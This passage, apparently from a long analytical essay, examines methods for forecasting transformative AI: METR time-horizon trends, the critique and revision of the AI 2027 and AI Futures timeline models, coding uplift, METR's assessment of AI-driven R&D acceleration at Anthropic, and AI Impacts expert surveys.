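| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
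| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (September 2029) | 67 months (June 2032) |

As in the compute models, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours rather than 27, each date moves later by only one doubling, which is 3.6 or 7 months. Kwa and colleagues also found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success adds 8 months at the faster pace or 16 at the slower one.

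Neither the table nor METR's data shows which row corresponds to transformative AI. Kwa and colleagues chose the work-month partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. They also cited an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month per task could write large applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant tasks of all kinds, and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

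Two forecasters for *AI 2027* looked at the same chart, but Nikola Jurkovic set their milestone at a task length of six weeks and Eli Lifland set it at ten years. The difference is about 80-fold, or 6.3 doublings, which would take almost two years at the faster pace and nearly four at the slower one. Lifland's figure was so high because he thought real work was much harder than METR's tests. Such a threshold is a judgment about how test results relate to real work, and nobody can check it until a model reaches that length.

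Cost is less of a problem for the extrapolation. A capability has to be affordable to count as buildable, and more than 80% of the successful runs in the 2025 study cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have charged for the same task.

Forecasters must also judge how fast the trend will grow in the future. Kwa and colleagues thought the speedup since 2024 might come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which could be either a one-time gain or the start of a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is also tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet. Growth could instead speed up, since Kwa and colleagues expected AI to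 automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is about their current length.

They also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth eventually. If an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, however long, at a given success rate, its horizon at that rate is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AGI arrived. This argument doesn't show whether the change would begin early enough to affect forecasts for the 2020s.

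### The two models behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic built faster-than-exponential growth into the timeline models they published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two months later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, examined both models and their code. The models forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which titotal describes as AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

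The first model, *time-horizon extension*, began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It calculated how long the horizon would take to reach the forecaster's threshold, then added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doublings, about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and the rest to slowing growth. The model then shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up AI research. It repeated the calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had set, to produce a distribution of dates.

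Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the second model, *benchmarks-and-gaps*. It started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering in machine learning. It then extended time horizons to a lower threshold of about 100 hours, and added the time needed to close a series of gaps between test performance and the real job, such as handling more complex engineering. Before any adjustment for faster research, the forecasters' central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon stage and another 24 for the gaps.

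### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve was titotal's main target. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction α less, the total time for endless doublings is a geometric series with a finite sum:

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ ÷ α

With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the sum is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. The formula gives no meaningful number past that point. T₀ ÷ α doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold, so this curve reaches any threshold within 45 months.

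A few cases show how much the shape of the curve matters. They leave out the extra speedup from AI research:

| Starting 80% horizon | Threshold | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Six weeks | 206 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the 80-fold disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the arrival date by only eight months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one, adds only about 15 months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from that starting point, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the runs used other curves.

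A curve that reaches infinity isn't necessarily wrong. As titotal acknowledged, it could be a good approximation for a short period, and the model stops using it at the threshold. But then the forecasters needed strong reasons for this particular curve, and titotal found theirs weak:

- They thought that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller step than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.
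- They cited the faster progress of 2024 and 2025, but a one-time move to a faster steady rate would explain it equally well.
- They argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. That makes public progress look faster than it really is, so it counts against their conclusion.

The fit to past data was also poor. titotal applied the research speedup to past years and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. With the research speedup included, even the "exponential" curve was faster than exponential. It matched METR's historical data loosely, and the median superexponential curve didn't match it at all.

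The forecasters also left out much of the uncertainty about the curve. They gave probabilities to three broad kinds of growth, but they allowed the superexponential kind only one shape, with α fixed at 10%. They also fixed the starting horizon, though METR had published wide error bars for it. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. METR's eleven data points are too few to show which is right.

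In the second model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and assumed a ceiling well above the best human's score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve showed AI already close to its maximum, which titotal didn't believe either. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway, because each forecaster had entered their own range of dates for that stage. titotal first said the write-up was false on this point, then apologized after finding that a table listed the ranges, but still thought the presentation was misleading.

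### What the forecasters changed

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and he accepted several points. He agreed to remove the argument about faster releases and to clarify where the RE-Bench dates came from, saying that the fitted curve had "informed" them. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s forecast didn't represent the model. The graph was a rough illustration that neither model had produced. (A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) used *AI 2027*'s superexponential line as a test, setting GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes against the four hours it showed for the end of 2025.)

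The team replied to criticism of the time-horizon model by saying that it was the simpler of the two models and that they did not rely on it. This answers little of the criticism, because the model they preferred also includes a horizon stage and applies the same research speedup. Lifland's median in the preferred model was four years later without that speedup.

Lifland had already been revising both models, and the new versions appeared in June 2025. He gave α a range instead of a single value, tested how the results changed under different assumptions and modeled the research speedup in more detail. His median dates shifted later by about two years, to 2030 in the preferred model. But he raised the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential to about 90%, with a delayed start in most runs. titotal welcomed the range for α but thought the delayed start had even less support,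 because the recent speedup in METR's data could no longer count as evidence for it.

The critique shows that the models' early dates came largely from the chosen curve and the forecasters' own estimates, and less from METR's data. It doesn't show that the dates were too early. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data. Five of them reached even Lifland's ten-year threshold by 2035, and the sixth leveled off below it. The group's later AI Futures Model relies more on how AI speeds up AI research.

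### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, a program can score the result, and nobody has to coordinate with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered models' success rates by about eight percentage points.

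On tasks of under an hour, though, success rates rose just as fast in the messier half as in the tidier half, by about 40 percentage points. If that holds more widely, messy work lags behind the trend by a fixed delay, which a forecaster can allow for by choosing a higher threshold. But the comparison covers only about two years and includes no very messy tasks.

The recent speedup may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes reinforcement learning much easier to apply. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore apply only to work whose answers programs can check.

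METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the evaluation designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below", according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That is substantial progress, but no one can calculate a doubling time from a few such ratings. Horizons on everyday company work may be far shorter than METR's, as the investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

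### Whose hours count

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the employees who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon means an hour of work for a skilled newcomer, which an experienced insider might finish in a few minutes. Measuring in insiders' hours would make the extrapolated dates 8 to 15 months later at the faster pace.

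Baselines like this affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by at most 10%. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12, but the doubling time is 4.8 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

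ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, its recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the people who timed the easy tasks would have needed. Recent models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's revised estimates are about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the growth between them was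 in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. Nobody knows whether there are similar ranges, or unusually hard ones, between 27 and 2,000 hours.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that all measures of AI capability lack the equal-sized units that temperature scales have. A claim that AI is improving "exponentially" is then partly a claim about the scale. Forecasters can answer that they need only the date when a trend line crosses a threshold, which doesn't require equal units. But they still need the line to stay straight, and if the scale is partly arbitrary, a straight line in the past is weaker evidence that it will stay straight.

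### Running out of long tasks

To measure a 27-hour horizon, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that models fail. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

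Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In March, Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could create such tasks fast enough. She guessed that horizons on the existing kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's later figure of 27 hours doesn't refute that guess, because it comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

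METR acknowledges the problem in the full title of its November post, which ends "and are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and METR's Matt Putz described work that depends on judgment as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". An extrapolation from 27 hours has less distance to cover than one from the 2025 figure of 59 minutes, but it starts from a less certain measurement, because people had mostly been timed on the earlier tasks. The tasks that would show whether the trend continues to a work-month or a work-year are also the hardest to build.

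## Model how AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same pace. From 2019 to 2025, people did nearly all the research behind each new model. If AI now does part of that research, each model helps produce the next one sooner, and a line fitted to earlier years gives dates that are too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which this feedback produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

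Two limits could cancel the speedup. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, so an AI that writes an experiment's code in an hour doesn't shorten the week the experiment takes to run. Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first. If AI doubles researchers' output while the next improvement takes twice the work, progress continues at the old pace.

Tom Davidson combined these effects in a model he published in 2023, and later models keep much of its structure. Davidson started from Cotra's brain-based requirement, divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. In the simulation, as AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson's settings gave AGI in about 2040, according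 to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), but newer data moved the date earlier.

### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced the two models behind *AI 2027*. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers. The model extends METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold and converts the result into a requirement for effective compute. Shortages of chips, money, staff or energy can slow progress in the model, and AI's own contribution to research can speed it up.

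The second stage is about *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder implements experiments faster but doesn't choose better ones, and with a fixed supply of chips, experiments are soon written faster than they can be run. Better taste eases this shortage by getting more out of each experiment. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long the stage takes depends on how far chips limit the gains from automated coding, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

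After that, people no longer contribute to the research, and improving taste competes with ideas that get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If a doubling also makes the AI's research 1.7 times as productive, the next doubling takes only 88% as long (1.5 ÷ 1.7), the one after that is shorter again, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If research becomes only 1.3 times as productive, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress fades until more compute arrives. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both outcomes. Some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. (The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice their lead over the median professional.)

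The published forecasts combined the model's output with the forecasters' own judgment. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. The 90th percentile in that forecast was 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model, which gave later dates. The group said that data supports only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

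The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, mostly because the group now modeled AI as contributing less to research before full automation. New measurements had a smaller effect.

### A smaller model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, the shape of time-horizon growth, can move the Automated Coder by two decades. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* offered a version with eight. Thomas Kwa, who had led METR's original time-horizon study, built it in about 15 hours. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and its core is two relations:

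research output = (human labor ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

yearly growth of software efficiency = research output ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. When AI does half of them, people concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast. At 99%, they finish the remainder a hundred times as fast. The exponent α reduces that gain, because extra labor adds less when chips are scarce. Kwa's ranges imply an α of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so even 99% automation multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5 with the same chips and staff.

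The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, which means that once software has become ten times as efficient, research output has to be 2 to 10 times as large to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

The share f of AI research that AI has automated rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, f was about 38% in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes a little over six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. At that pace, f would reach 99% around late 2031, between five and six years later. The full simulation, which also includes slower compute growth after 2029 and faster progress from automation,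 gives a median date of 2032.

Kwa made several assumptions that delay the date. In the model, AI never automates all research tasks, extra automated work can't substitute for the tasks people still do, and capability never grows faster than its inputs allow. One other assumption, that unlimited compute can produce unlimited progress, makes the date earlier. The results depended most on β and on how quickly capability gains turn into automation, yet a β as high as 0.9 still gave 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

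However, much of what skeptics believe falls under the exception for a wall. The model starts from today's fast growth, and its parameter ranges are educated guesses drawn partly from other timeline models, so its rough agreement with the AI Futures Model isn't independent confirmation. Kwa also saw no practical way to test the model against the past, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

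### Extrapolating uplift

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work. An engineer with an uplift of 2x does in one day what used to take two. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made coding uplift their preferred way of dating the Automated Coder, partly because they could say more confidently what uplift it requires than what time horizon. Their simplest version has three inputs. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, which leaves only the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate:

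uplift after m months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

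| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed to reach 20x | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | 4.25 | February 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The threshold matters less. The full AI Futures Model uses 32x in its median case, which adds only three and a half months.

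Even present uplift is hard to measure. METR's experiments with software developers give the low end of the estimates. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Later data suggested a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR's February update (2026) called this very weak evidence. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Developers who expected AI to help them were also less willing to take part, which biases the estimate downward.

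The highest estimate comes from Anthropic, whose staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey. If that applied to all their work, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues, Anthropic would value its AI as much as having technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post judged this very unlikely. Uplift can also be estimated from how much code people produce. METR (2026) calculated in July that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. That assumes the new code is as valuable as the old, but AI may just write longer code.

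The doubling time is estimated from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they always exaggerate the part above 1x by the same factor.

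Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and the group found this agreement somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the threshold for each method, and within three months they had new evidence that all the dates were too late.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly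 for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably gaining ability on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), yearly gains rose from about 15 points to about 29, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

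That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers only errors in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 times, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

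Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models released to staff since then make a lasting change in that rate more plausible, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took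 a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes the compute Anthropic spends on experiments as a further cause. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. If experiment compute has been growing faster than it used to, some of the 80% is due to chips, and that part wouldn't feed back into itself as AI improves.

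Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which are largely what modelers need. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, but it reported seeing no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

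In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

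### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that better algorithms and larger training runs each used to add one unit a year to the growth of effective compute, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has sped up two- to threefold.

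Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labor and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so speeding it up two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor needed further. Cotra's estimate is about 10x, with wide uncertainty. She means that every researcher would get ten days' work done per day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

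Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, 12x on average, in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the square root. With an exponent of 0.35, the top of the range in Kwa's model, the same two- to threefold speedup would take 7 to 23 times the labor.

If coding uplift was 10x in November 2026, the August model needs only about one more doubling to reach 20x, which puts the Automated Coder in April 2027. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. A reader who can't reconcile this with researchers working ten times as fast has a reason to doubt one of the calculation's starting assumptions, either that progress doubled or that AI caused most of the increase.

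### Moving medians

The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier at each update in 2026:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, "likely" | During 2027 | During 2027 |

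The first change had several causes, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Results from METR's new tasks and from new models showed time horizons growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

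The change in August was smaller, and the forecasts still had very long tails. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029.

The last change is larger than it looks because November's row is for a harder milestone. In the model, the Superhuman AI Researcher comes after the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's median had been January 2030. So in under three months, Lifland's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved at least two years earlier. The group named METR's assessment as the largest single reason.

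### Repairing a model that was surprised

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly 80% of the extra 0.9, added to the original pace of 1). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Greenblatt had also expected less, only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, the AI Futures Project made a mistake in 2025 when it decided to assume smaller gains before full automation.

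The group then kept the same parameter ranges but looked only at the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply.

Simpler calculations gave somewhat later dates:

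| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods don't provide five separate pieces of evidence, because they draw repeatedly on METR's assessment and on Anthropic's own reports.

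Filtering out the runs that contradict new data is a legitimate way to learn from it. A forecaster who accepts METR's figure can't keep the August dates, and filtering shows which way to move them and roughly how far. But the result is reliable only if METR's figure is accurate and the remaining runs resemble the real world.

The first condition matters a great deal when the observation was so unexpected. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by at least 1.7 times, and that METR would report something like its actual findings 60% of the time with such a speedup and 10% of the time without one. The chance of the speedup then rises to 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.096), or 20%, so someone who fully trusted the August model would still think it unlikely. The filter sets the chance at 100%, which means trusting METR's estimate far more than the model. That may well be right, but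 it is odd to rely on the model for February after distrusting it about November.

The surviving runs may also differ from Anthropic in how they reach 1.7x. They tend to get there because their AI already has good research taste by September 2026, equal in the median run to that of a median human researcher. If Anthropic's speedup came mainly from faster coding or from more chips for experiments, the rapid progress that follows in those runs is of little use to forecasters. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They published within five days of METR's report because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

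The group's overall forecast is more cautious than the filter, since it allows any date in 2027. Tadepalli objects to the group's odds on AI automating all white-collar work before 2028, because METR's evidence covers only how quickly AI is taking over AI research. People who expect transformative AI much later often accept that AI could soon take over AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that AI companies don't have. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field is one more stage of AI research. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

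## Ask many experts and combine their answers

The dates from the AI Futures Model depend heavily on what a few forecasters believe about research taste, uplift and the shape of a growth curve. Surveying many experts avoids relying on any single modeler's assumptions. Respondents can draw on what they know from their own work, and if some predict dates that are too early and others predict dates that are too late, their errors partly cancel in the average.

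How much the errors cancel depends on whether they are independent. Suppose 1,700 researchers each misjudge a date by about 30 years, at random in either direction. Their average is off by only about 30 ÷ √1,700 years, or nine months. But if reading the same papers and seeing the same product launches also shifts everyone's estimate ten years later, the average will be about ten years too late no matter how many people answer.

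Grace and colleagues make a modest case for asking AI researchers for forecasts. The researchers know the technology and have watched it progress, but they have no special skill at forecasting, and experts in other fields have often forecast badly. Still, the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, using nearly identical questions. It invites people who recently published at leading AI research venues. For the 2023 survey, it found email addresses for 20,066 authors and offered them $50 each. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

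| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | HLMI, median | Full automation of labor, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | – | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey's wider choice of venues doesn't explain the larger shift, because NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers as the other respondents that year.

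Respondents in both years also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the expected wait also shrank by a much smaller proportion for the tasks than for HLMI, where it fell by about a third. Part of the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast may therefore reflect a change in the general mood about AI more than new views on what it would soon be able to do.

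More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts released in September 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in the same month the survey was released.

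The surveys contain little evidence about why people chose their dates, though in 2023 some respondents were asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the price of computation would have slowed progress most, and that halving algorithmic progress or research effort would have slowed it least. If they used the same beliefs to choose their dates, they may have made a mistake like Cotra's, whose forecast was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. But an unusual number answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

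Respondents were also fairly doubtful about the feedback loop in the previous section's models. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years.

### Who answers

One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the 15% response rate could bias the results, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Sarma and colleagues are similarly concerned that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

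AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left because of the questions.

Most of this defense is about the survey's questions on human extinction. For the dates, the most useful check is to compare respondents by where they studied. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's date slightly earlier. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that prominent researchers were also underrepresented, since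 those with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

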